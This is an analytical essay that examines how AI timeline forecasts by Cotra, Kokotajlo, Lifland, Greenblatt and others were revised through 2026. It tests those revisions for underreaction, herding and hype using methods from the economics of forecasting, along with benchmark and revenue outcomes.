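*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports the only revision in the table that compares two medians for the same milestone. One revision isn't enough for a sign count or for Nordhaus's regression, which needs at least two. AI production parity applies the parity test to the whole industry behind AI, including chip factories and power plants. Adding 2030 to the end of the series would make it look longer but mix two different events.

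In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. A rational forecaster at 15% could have given up to a 43% chance (15/35) of later rising to 35%, so the size of the change isn't evidence of a mistake.

The most important reason for the revision was a change in Cotra's model. She had assumed that transformative AI would need to do almost everything a remote scientific worker can do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up everything else. This argument did not depend on anything that happened after 2020, so a reader who already accepted it could have predicted the direction of the revision.

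Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress offered a better chance to predict a revision. The 2020 report assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two and a half years. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether Cotra still believed this, having heard that newer data suggested a halving every year. Someone replied that the only source seemed to be a 2020 study, which had found a halving time of 16 months. Cotra had chosen a slower rate because the study covered narrow tasks on which many researchers were directly trying to improve performance.

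Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that algorithms improved by about 200% a year, rather than the 30% Cotra assumed, and that Cotra had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The published halving time implies an improvement of 68% a year. Using that figure would have closed about 30% of the gap between Cotra's assumption and the later estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale.

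Cotra's clearest foreseeable revision was to a smaller forecast. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The 80th percentile was about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 14.5 hours, a figure it lowered to about 12 in March after correcting a bug. Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

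Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) calculated that, in January, the trend since 2019 had implied 16 hours, the trend since 2024 had implied 43, and the trend in 2025 alone had implied 54. Cotra had taken the 2024 trend seriously and conceded that her median, and especially her 80th percentile, should have been higher.

The median of 24 hours is a defensible compromise because it is close to the midpoint of 16 and 43 hours on a logarithmic scale. The 80th percentile is harder to defend. If the faster trend had a 40% chance of continuing, and the result was equally likely to fall above or below it, that alone would give a 20% chance of more than 43 hours. Going from 24 hours to 100 takes about two doublings, and extrapolating the faster trends would have added 0.8 to 1.2 of them to the earlier forecast, so roughly half of the revision was foreseeable.

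Cotra's errors have gone in both directions. For 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated annualized AI revenue, predicting $17 billion when the reported figure was $30.5 billion.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists AGI medians for Kokotajlo from 2018 and Lifland from 2021. The tables below add the updates of April and November 2026 and sort the revisions by cause. "New evidence" means an observation the forecaster did not have before, "parameter" means a different value for a model input, and "model" means a new argument, a new structure or a corrected mistake.

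Kokotajlo's revisions:

| Date of forecast | Old median | New median | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2070 | 2050 | None listed | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2050 | 2030 | None listed | Unknown |
| August 2021 | 2030 | 2029 | None listed | Unknown |
| December 2022 | 2029 | 2027 | Joined OpenAI | Perhaps new evidence |
| February 2025 | 2027 | 2028 | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work | Model |
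| August 2025 | 2028 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt about recent progress | New evidence |
| November 2025 | End of 2029 | Around 2030 | Events slower than in *AI 2027* | New evidence |
| January 2026 | Around 2030 | December 2030 | A new model | Model |
| April 2026 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding | New evidence, parameter |
| November 2026 | About 2029 | Around the end of 2027 | AI speeding up AI research | New evidence |

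Lifland's revisions:

| Date of forecast | Old median | New median | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2060 | 2050 | Surprising results on math and knowledge tests | New evidence |
| January 2024 | 2050 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and Cotra's update | New evidence, other people's views |
| Mid-2024 | 2038 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines | Other people's views |
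| December 2024 | 2035 | 2032 | Early model results, high scores on AI research tasks | Model, new evidence |
| April 2025 | 2032 | 2031 | The models published with *AI 2027* | Model |
| July 2025 | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to those models, signs that AI tools slowed programmers down | Model, new evidence |
| November 2025 | 2033 | 2035 | Early results from a new model | Model |
| April 2026 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding | New evidence, parameter |
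| November 2026 | About 2033 | Around the end of 2027 or somewhat later | AI speeding up AI research | New evidence |

The November 2026 entries are rough, because all the authors together gave a range of 35–65% for the chance of TED-AI before 2028.

The oldest entries are rough too. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The AI Futures Project guessed that these meant medians of about 2070 and 2050, so a rise of ten percentage points became a shift of 20 years. The November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which need not be the same as AGI.

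In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. According to a note added that November, 2027 was the year the authors considered most likely, and their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and other authors had medians as late as the early 2030s. The scenario therefore did not forecast that AGI would probably arrive by 2027, and a tester should not use its date as the first entry in a series of medians.

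A commenter on *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out a further problem with the group's method. They understood the group to have built the scenario by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. If each step has a small chance of a long delay, a scenario made of the most likely steps will usually finish earlier than the most likely date for the whole sequence.

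The medians did move later in 2025, largely because the group changed its models. One of the scenario's two models extrapolated METR's task lengths. The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark, then added time for the gap between the benchmark and real work. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) shows that corrections a month later moved Lifland's two median dates for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030.

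Readers could partly have foreseen from the published disagreement that the forecast would lengthen, but not by how much. Three professional forecasters had used the second method for the same publication and got 2032. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was already 2030, because he allowed for the models being wrong. When the corrected models gave 2029 and 2030, someone who had allowed for exactly these mistakes would have had no reason to change their forecast. But finding two mistakes can make a forecaster suspect there are more, and Lifland also had to consider the evidence about slower programmers.

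### The reversal of 2026

The group's forecasts for particular milestones show the 2026 reversal in more detail:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | |
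| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo's largest changes were to two parameters. He cut the doubling time for METR's task lengths from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the length of the tasks an AI must complete 80% of the time to count as an Automated Coder, from three years to one. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he made the second change because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

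If task lengths grow exponentially, the effect of each change is easy to estimate. In January, the wait until late 2029 was about 3.8 years. The faster doubling time shortens this to 3.8 × 4/5.5, or 2.8 years. Reducing the required length by a factor of three removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The new date is spring 2028, close to the published median of mid-2028. The group's model is more complicated, but these two parameters can account for nearly the whole revision.

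The change in the doubling time may not have been foreseeable. Wiblin describes METR's trend as one doubling every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterward. The old estimate of 5.5 months was halfway between them. A forecaster who thought each trend equally likely to continue would have learned something from every new model that stayed on the faster one. The shorter task requirement is harder to judge, because Kokotajlo had not said in advance what a model would have to do to justify it.

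In August the group changed its model. Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and needed to reach 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months:

log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

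This gives May 2028. The full model also includes AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo also used revenue and task lengths as alternative methods, and reached an overall median of November 2027.

The group said its August timelines hadn't changed much, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder had each moved about half a year earlier. The event being forecast had also changed slightly, because Lifland and colleagues decided that all forecasts would now assume AI progress goes as fast as technically feasible. Previously, they had not been clear about whether they were allowing for government intervention and other slowdowns. Removing such delays makes the forecast dates earlier even without any news about AI, so a tester can't treat the whole half-year as a change of mind.

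The November revision began with new evidence from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches METR's figures if the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). In August, even the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had assigned less than a 4% probability to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

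An outcome with a 4% probability under a model does not prove the model wrong. Over ten independent predictions of this kind, a correct model would still produce at least one such surprise about a third of the time. Lifland and colleagues did conclude that the model had gone wrong somewhere, but they could not settle on a cause. The 4% also came from the model alone, while their overall beliefs allowed for mistakes in it.

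The size of the surprise would justify a large revision if the estimate were accurate. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and a rational forecaster has to allow for that uncertainty. Suppose a speed-up this large had a prior probability of 4%, and METR would report one 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the probability is

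(0.04 × 0.70) / (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.10) ≈ 23%

These error rates are invented, but they show why keeping only the model's histories with a 1.7 speed-up can move a forecast too far. That method gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The group also used simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods relied on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

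Part of the November revision was foreseeable from the August update. Surveys of Anthropic employees had put coding uplift at 4 in April, and the group calculated that uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.5 months. With these numbers, the simple formula from August would have given a date of May 2027 for an Automated Coder, a year earlier than with Kokotajlo's inputs. Kokotajlo chose more cautious numbers because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly. A reader who trusted the surveys more could have predicted the direction of the next revision, but only by relying on a judgment about bias that nobody could yet check.

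### Ryan Greenblatt

Greenblatt's record is short but well suited to testing because it includes three probabilities for nearly the same event, the full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029.

| Date of forecast | Probability | Main stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% | | |
| August 2025 | 15% | Very fast progress had not appeared | New evidence |
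| Spring 2026 | About 26% | Models did better than expected, especially on large tasks that are easy to check | New evidence |

Greenblatt also gave a 30% chance of AI research parity by the end of 2028. Using that figure as the last entry would add four points to the rise only because parity is easier to reach.

In August 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted that METR's task lengths would double about every 170 days over the next two years, although they had doubled every 135 days so far that year. Greenblatt suspected that the recent speed came from a one-time jump. Later measurements showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2025. Greenblatt, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland had all moved their estimates part of the way back toward the slower historical trend, and all four revised them when the fast trend continued. Their revisions are not four separate tests, because they all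 responded to the same surprise.

The trend explains only part of the spring revision. Greenblatt had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long when they were easy to check and needed few new ideas, but the factor was around 20. Redwood Research describes AI systems completing software projects that would take a person months. Nothing in the August forecast suggested such a large gap, so most of this part of the revision was probably unforeseeable.

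The rise almost exactly reversed the earlier fall, but this doesn't show that the August revision was an overreaction. A rational forecaster at 15% has up to a 58% chance (15/26) of reaching 26%, so the reversal was unremarkable. Greenblatt also described these probabilities as unstable and had moved toward longer timelines after another week of thought, so noise could explain part of both revisions.

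Greenblatt's two revisions form only one pair for Nordhaus's regression. The slope is −0.11/0.10, or −1.1, without a constant and undefined with one. Excess movement is +0.03, which means very little for a single unresolved event.

### Counting signs and testing for momentum

Kokotajlo and Lifland have each made enough revisions to compare how many moved AGI earlier with how many moved it later. These counts exclude August 2026, when the changes were small and the forecasts' assumptions changed. Six of Kokotajlo's ten revisions moved AGI earlier and four moved it later. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 75% of the time. Seven of Lifland's nine revisions moved AGI earlier, and a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time. Even a rational forecaster can be more likely to revise in one direction if their forecasts are skewed, so neither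 count is good evidence of drift.

The order of Kokotajlo's revisions is more striking. He moved his forecast earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier twice. If these ten revisions came in random order, they would form three or fewer unbroken runs in the same direction only 5% of the time. This looks like momentum, but the three revisions between August 2025 and January 2026 could reflect one gradual change that Kokotajlo described three times. Counting them as one raises the chance of three or fewer runs to 29%.

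Nordhaus's regression uses the sizes of the revisions as well as their signs. The calculation below treats "2030" as the middle of 2030, as the AI Futures Project does. It stops in April 2026 because the November update gave no exact medians for TED-AI.

| Forecaster | Start of record | Pairs of revisions | Slope without a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 | 8 | +0.52 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | 6 | +0.21 |
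| Lifland | 2021 | 7 | +0.62 |
| Lifland | January 2024 | 5 | +0.41 |

All four slopes are positive, as they would be if the forecasters underreacted. But the first depends almost entirely on one pair, the two 20-year changes in 2020, which accounts for 400 of the 422 units in the numerator. Lifland's slope from 2021 has a standard error of about 0.2, so it differs from zero, but two pairs that share the 12-year change of January 2024 account for 156 of the 167 units in its numerator. Steady drift can also look like momentum when the regression has no constant. With a constant, the slope is still about 0.6, but its standard error rises to about 0.3, so it is not significant with only seven pairs. The other two slopes have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5, so neither differs clearly from zero. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work together and share models, so their results are not independent evidence.

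The regression also ignores the passage of time. Under the forecast Ord described, a quiet year should move Kokotajlo's median about six months later. This would explain about half a year of the nearly two and a half years that his median moved back between February 2025 and January 2026. The older forecasts don't include enough of the distribution to make the same correction.

### Dates that hardly moved

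Some forecasters have hardly revised their dates. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Both kept to roughly the same date for more than two decades. They score well on every test of drift or momentum because a series without revisions has an average revision of zero.

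But someone who ignores all evidence would get the same score. A constant median date also hides large changes in belief. Suppose a forecaster in January 2000 thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. With a constant hazard, that means a 2.4% chance each year. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026 and the forecaster's median is still the end of 2028, the annual chance over the remaining two years must be about 29%. The forecaster may have had good reasons for this increase, but the unchanged date doesn't show what they were.

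A constant date is easier to justify if the original forecast was narrow. Kurzweil and Legg extrapolated computing power to the level they thought the human brain used. Someone confident in that method would have thought AGI had almost no chance of arriving before the 2020s, so two decades without it would have given them little reason to change their date. If the hardware also improved on schedule, the date could rationally stay the same. To check this, a tester would need Kurzweil's and Legg's full probability distributions from around 2000 and a record of what they expected to happen along the way.

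Their dates may also be famous partly because they now look plausible. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same general method to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. If 20 people each pick a year at random between 2010 and 2100, there is about a two in three chance that at least one pick will fall within two years of a given year in the middle of that range.

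Kokotajlo's forecast could look just as steady to someone who checked it only in November 2020, when the median was 2030, and in January 2026, when it was December 2030. Between those dates, the median was 2027 for more than two years.

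## Telling underreaction, herding and hype apart

Several errors could make AGI forecasts drift or make one revision predict the next, and they call for different corrections. Forecasters who underreacted moved less than the evidence warranted and should move further. Those caught up in hype revised because of attention or enthusiasm and should move back. Forecasters who herded revised toward other people's forecasts more than those people's information justified. They should return to their own evidence, which could move their forecasts in either direction. If a published average merely lags behind its contributors' forecasts, the contributors don't need to revise them.

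### What each cause leaves behind

In the table below, a forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it is positive when AI makes more progress than people predicted. The last column covers errors that follow a revision toward faster progress.

| Cause | Successive revisions | Later reversal | Spread between forecasters | Response to others' forecasts | Forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
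| Rational learning | Uncorrelated | Not predictable | Narrows as people see the same evidence | In proportion to what others know | Zero on average |
| Underreaction | Positive correlation | None; more moves the same way | Old disagreements last | Often too weak | Positive |
| Herding | Positive, as people follow one another | Only if the leaders were wrong | Narrows without new evidence | Too strong | Shared by most forecasters, with either sign |
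| Hype | Positive at first, negative over longer periods | Yes | Either way | Strong, as is the response to publicity | Negative |
| Mechanical lag | Positive, but only in the published average | None | Old entries sit far from new ones | None | Positive in the average, zero for fresh entries |

Correlated revisions alone reveal little about the cause of drift, since every candidate except rational learning can produce them. Forecast errors are more useful for distinguishing underreaction from hype. If forecasters raise their expectations and AI progress then exceeds the new forecast, they probably raised them too little. To distinguish underreaction from a mechanical lag, a tester needs individual forecasts as well as the average.

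### Errors in the average forecast

Economists have a standard way to measure this. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used the regression

outcome − average forecast = c + β × (latest revision of the average forecast) + error

If every forecaster is rational and has all the available information, β is zero. If β is positive, the outcome tends to be higher than the forecast after an upward revision and lower after a downward one, so the average forecast underreacts. A negative β means it overreacts. The constant c measures any steady optimism or pessimism.

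A positive β need not mean that anybody is irrational. Suppose that each quarter a share λ of forecasters learn nothing new and keep their old forecasts, while the rest learn everything. If E(t) is the forecast of somebody with all the current information, the average forecast is

F(t) = (1 − λ) × E(t) + λ × F(t−1)

and rearranging gives

E(t) − F(t) = [λ/(1 − λ)] × [F(t) − F(t−1)]

The outcome differs from E(t) only by news that nobody could have predicted, so β equals λ/(1 − λ). If everyone instead updates each quarter but sees only noisy evidence, a rational forecaster gives that evidence a weight G of less than one, and β equals (1 − G)/G, which is also positive.

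In the working paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, for professional forecasts of US inflation between 1969 and 2010. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by about 1.2 points. That implies a λ of 0.55, or an average of six to seven months between updates. The forecasters could not have used this pattern to correct themselves, because they did not see the average when they answered. Metaculus publishes its average, so its users are better able to correct for such a pattern.

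Reputation could produce the same result. If forecasters dislike changing a published number, they may minimize

(outcome − forecast)² + α × (revision)²

on average, and their errors will then equal α times their revisions, plus unpredictable news. Coibion and Gorodnichenko thought this unlikely to explain their result, because they found similar patterns among consumers and in financial markets, where nobody has a forecasting reputation to protect. AGI forecasters who publish under their own names do have one.

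The inflation result depends heavily on the 1970s, as Hajdini and Kurmann's start dates suggested. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Frydman and Tabor (2025) estimated a slope of 1.117 for that decade and 0.072 for 1980–2019. When they estimated from the data when the slope changed, it was significantly positive only from 1972 to early 1974. The best-known evidence of underreaction among professional forecasters may therefore come from a couple of years of unusual inflation. The period since 2022 could be similarly unusual for AI, and a slope estimated from it might not hold later.

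A tester without outcomes can still estimate λ. Subtracting the equation for F(t−1) from the one for F(t) gives

F(t) − F(t−1) = (1 − λ) × [E(t) − E(t−1)] + λ × [F(t−1) − F(t−2)]

so λ is the slope in Nordhaus's regression of each revision on the last. A slope of 0.55 there corresponds to a β of about 1.2. But the equation assumes that sluggishness causes the correlation. Growing enthusiasm can also produce a run of revisions in one direction, and only outcomes or a later reversal would expose it.

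### How individuals can overreact while the average underreacts

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression on individual forecasters, using each person's own revisions and errors. They used 22 series of forecasts of the US economy and interest rates from two surveys. The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 series, and significantly so in nine. For individual forecasters, it was negative in 14, and significantly so in eight.

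| Forecast | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | +0.56 | −0.22 |
| State and local government spending | +0.63 | −0.43 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | +0.82 | +0.34 |

In the first two rows, the average forecast moved too little even though individual forecasters moved too much. Suppose, for example, that a benchmark score will turn out 20 points higher than everybody expected. One forecaster's evidence points to a rise of 40 points and another's to no rise. The evidence is right on average, but each piece is so noisy that it should get only half weight. Rational forecasters would therefore raise their forecasts by 20 and 0 points, an average of 10. If both instead give their evidence three quarters of full weight, they raise their forecasts by 30 and 0 points, an average of 15. That average is still five points too small,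 but the first forecaster has moved ten points too far.

With many forecasters whose errors are independent, let g be the weight that each person's evidence deserves and w the weight they give it. The noise cancels in the average, which moves by w times the true change and leaves 1 − w still to come. The two slopes are

slope for the average = (1 − w)/w

slope for individuals = (g − w)/w

With g = 0.5 and w = 0.75, the slope is +0.33 for the average forecast and −0.33 for individual forecasts. Any w between g and 1 gives the same signs. The forecasters in this example give their evidence 50% too much weight, which is about the size of the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues estimated.

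Careless answers could also make individuals appear to overreact, since an answer that happens to be too high raises the revision and lowers the error. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions of the forecast for one quarter with errors in the forecast for another, and still found a negative relationship.

This explanation works only if forecasters have different evidence. In 77% of quarters, fewer than 80% of nominal GDP forecasters revised in the same direction. AGI forecasters share much more of their evidence, such as model releases and METR's measurements. If everyone sees the same noisy number, the noise does not cancel, and the slope for the average also becomes (g − w)/w. So if the average AGI forecast responds too slowly to news, the cause is less likely to be scattered information and more likely to be old entries or underreaction by individual forecasters.

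Individual slopes also help to detect herding. In an earlier draft of *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) pointed out that people who shade their forecasts toward the average give too little weight to their own evidence. This should make individual slopes positive, but most were negative. People who smooth their forecasts to protect a reputation should show positively correlated revisions, but the correlation was close to zero for the vast majority of forecasters. Neither habit seems to dominate among professional economists, although Bordalo and colleagues mention other work in which forecasters who had strayed from the consensus tended to move back.

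If everybody moves their forecast toward the current average, the average stays where it was. Herding can shift the average only if people follow a particular leader or an average that is out of date. Anyone who explains the drift of AGI timelines by herding therefore has to identify which leader or outdated average people were following.

### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Nobody can run the error regression on AGI forecasts, because AGI has no agreed resolution. The errors have to come from nearer milestones.

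In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including those he gave as a member of LEAP, the monthly panel of experts and superforecasters. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
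| Length of tasks completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most panelists', so the typical panelist's error was larger than his. He had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. He blames his errors on two mistakes. He placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one, and he thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. On a steady trend, a low score is as likely to go from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate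 afterward.

The panel was still underestimating progress in the spring of 2026. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its April survey, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR's measurement of 8 May, published before the survey closed, was already 3.1 hours.

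Those medians match the old trend closely. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours in late April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December. At the newer rate of one every four months, it becomes 6.4 hours, close to the six Todd had predicted. The match with the old trend could be a coincidence, since few people may have done this calculation, but the panel's answers don't reflect the acceleration of 2024. Its longer forecast was even more cautious. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks in 2030, which would mean roughly three years per doubling from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026.

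AI researchers made a larger error. In December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Assuming a constant hazard, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

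Earlier forecasts erred in the same direction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate and that both underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that they did so on all three benchmarks it names, which cover competition math, general knowledge and reading long texts.

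The same people overestimated improvements in climate technology. They can't simply have been reluctant to predict change, so the explanation has to involve AI in particular.

The tournament and Todd's review cover periods that barely overlap, so together they are better evidence than either alone. But if forecasters were unbiased and each period brought one surprise that affected all their forecasts, there would still be a one in four chance that both surprises were toward faster progress.

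These errors are also weaker evidence of underreaction than they seem. β, the relationship between errors and revisions, measures underreaction. Most of the scored forecasts are single answers with no earlier forecast to compare them with, so they mainly help estimate c, the average error. A forecaster who started out too skeptical but then updated correctly on all the evidence would also see AI beat their forecasts for a while.

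### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

A different group did much better over part of the same period. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to be able to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the outcomes.

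| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; an expert solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
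| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did.

Even the revenue error is partly due to stale data. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an August number for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The stale figure therefore explains about 40% of the miss, and the forecasters' reaction to the evidence explains at most the rest.

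This group expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP more than half a year later and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends heavily on which forecasters a tester picks.

Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Lifland and colleagues estimated that events moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 80%, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take two and a half. Revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

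Earlier Metaculus questions about AI don't show a clear error either. Grilo's movement test on 199 of them, described above, found no significant departure from rational updating, though it could not show whether people overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress.

If hype had driven forecasts generally, AI should have fallen short of most of them. It fell modestly short of the most enthusiastic forecasts but beat those of the broader panels, which is evidence against general hype. The claim that company leaders exaggerate has more support, although steady exaggeration would not by itself make anyone's forecasts drift.

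### Before and after o3

The survey by Binksmith and colleagues also gives rare direct evidence of how forecasters react to news. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath when the previous best was 2%, so some people answered the same question before the news and others after it.

According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about ten points too high afterward. The outcome was 40.7%, so the median rose from roughly 10% to roughly 50%. For the regression, this is a single observation with an error of −10 points after a revision of +40. The ratio of −0.25 suggests mild overreaction.

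Part of the overshoot came from the 24% figure, which OpenAI had measured. The question resolved on Epoch AI's own tests, where o3's best score was closer to 19%, so anyone who built on OpenAI's figure started about five points too high, half the size of the final error. A reasonable forecast can also miss by ten points. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer still expected a score clearly above 50%.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. Some respondents extrapolated from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, but that score counted the best of five attempts, and the survey allowed only one. The median forecast was 88%, seven points too high.

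Forecasts made after the o3 announcement were generally more optimistic, but optimism about benchmarks other than FrontierMath predated it. Cotra's overoptimistic forecasts for those benchmarks date from 13 December, about a week earlier, according to Planned Obsolescence.

Different people answered before and after, so the comparison has the same weakness as a repeated cross-section. Late respondents may have had other reasons for optimism. But the window was only seven weeks, and a modest change in the mix of respondents can't explain a fivefold jump in the median.

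Forecasters clearly did not ignore o3. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a similar pattern in economics, where professional forecasters adjusted to the September 11 attacks without their usual delay, and their delays also shrank a few quarters into a recession. AI forecasters seem to have responded quickly to a dramatic announcement but slowly to a continuing trend. The laboratory experiments described earlier, in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, would suggest the opposite. A tester who pools every revision could miss both errors, so it would be better to look for momentum separately in periods without a famous release.

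### Whether benchmark errors carry over to AGI dates

A forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores may still have a sound forecast of when AGI will arrive. Suppose they expect AI to master a benchmark in four years and to reach AGI ten years after that, but AI masters the benchmark in one year.

If only that stage went faster than expected, the total wait falls from 14 years to 11. If all progress is four times as fast as the forecaster thought, it falls to three and a half years. If the benchmark needed less general ability than it seemed to, the wait stays at 14 years. The same error therefore supports a revision of zero to more than ten years, depending on its cause.

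Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They differ less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much high scores would mean. The survey results fit this, since people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Accuracy on benchmarks therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's AGI dates.

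Revenue and employment might be better guides, since they depend on whether AI does useful work. Revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected, but most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd counts that as correct. A tester has more reason to apply these errors to an AGI question about what AI systems can do than to one that requires AI to transform the economy.

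The mathematics error is harder to dismiss as a benchmark quirk, because researchers were asked about an open problem whose solution could not have been in the training data. An early solution is evidence about AI's capacity for original reasoning, and someone who thought AGI was distant because AI lacked that ability should have moved their date earlier.

### Which signatures appear in the record

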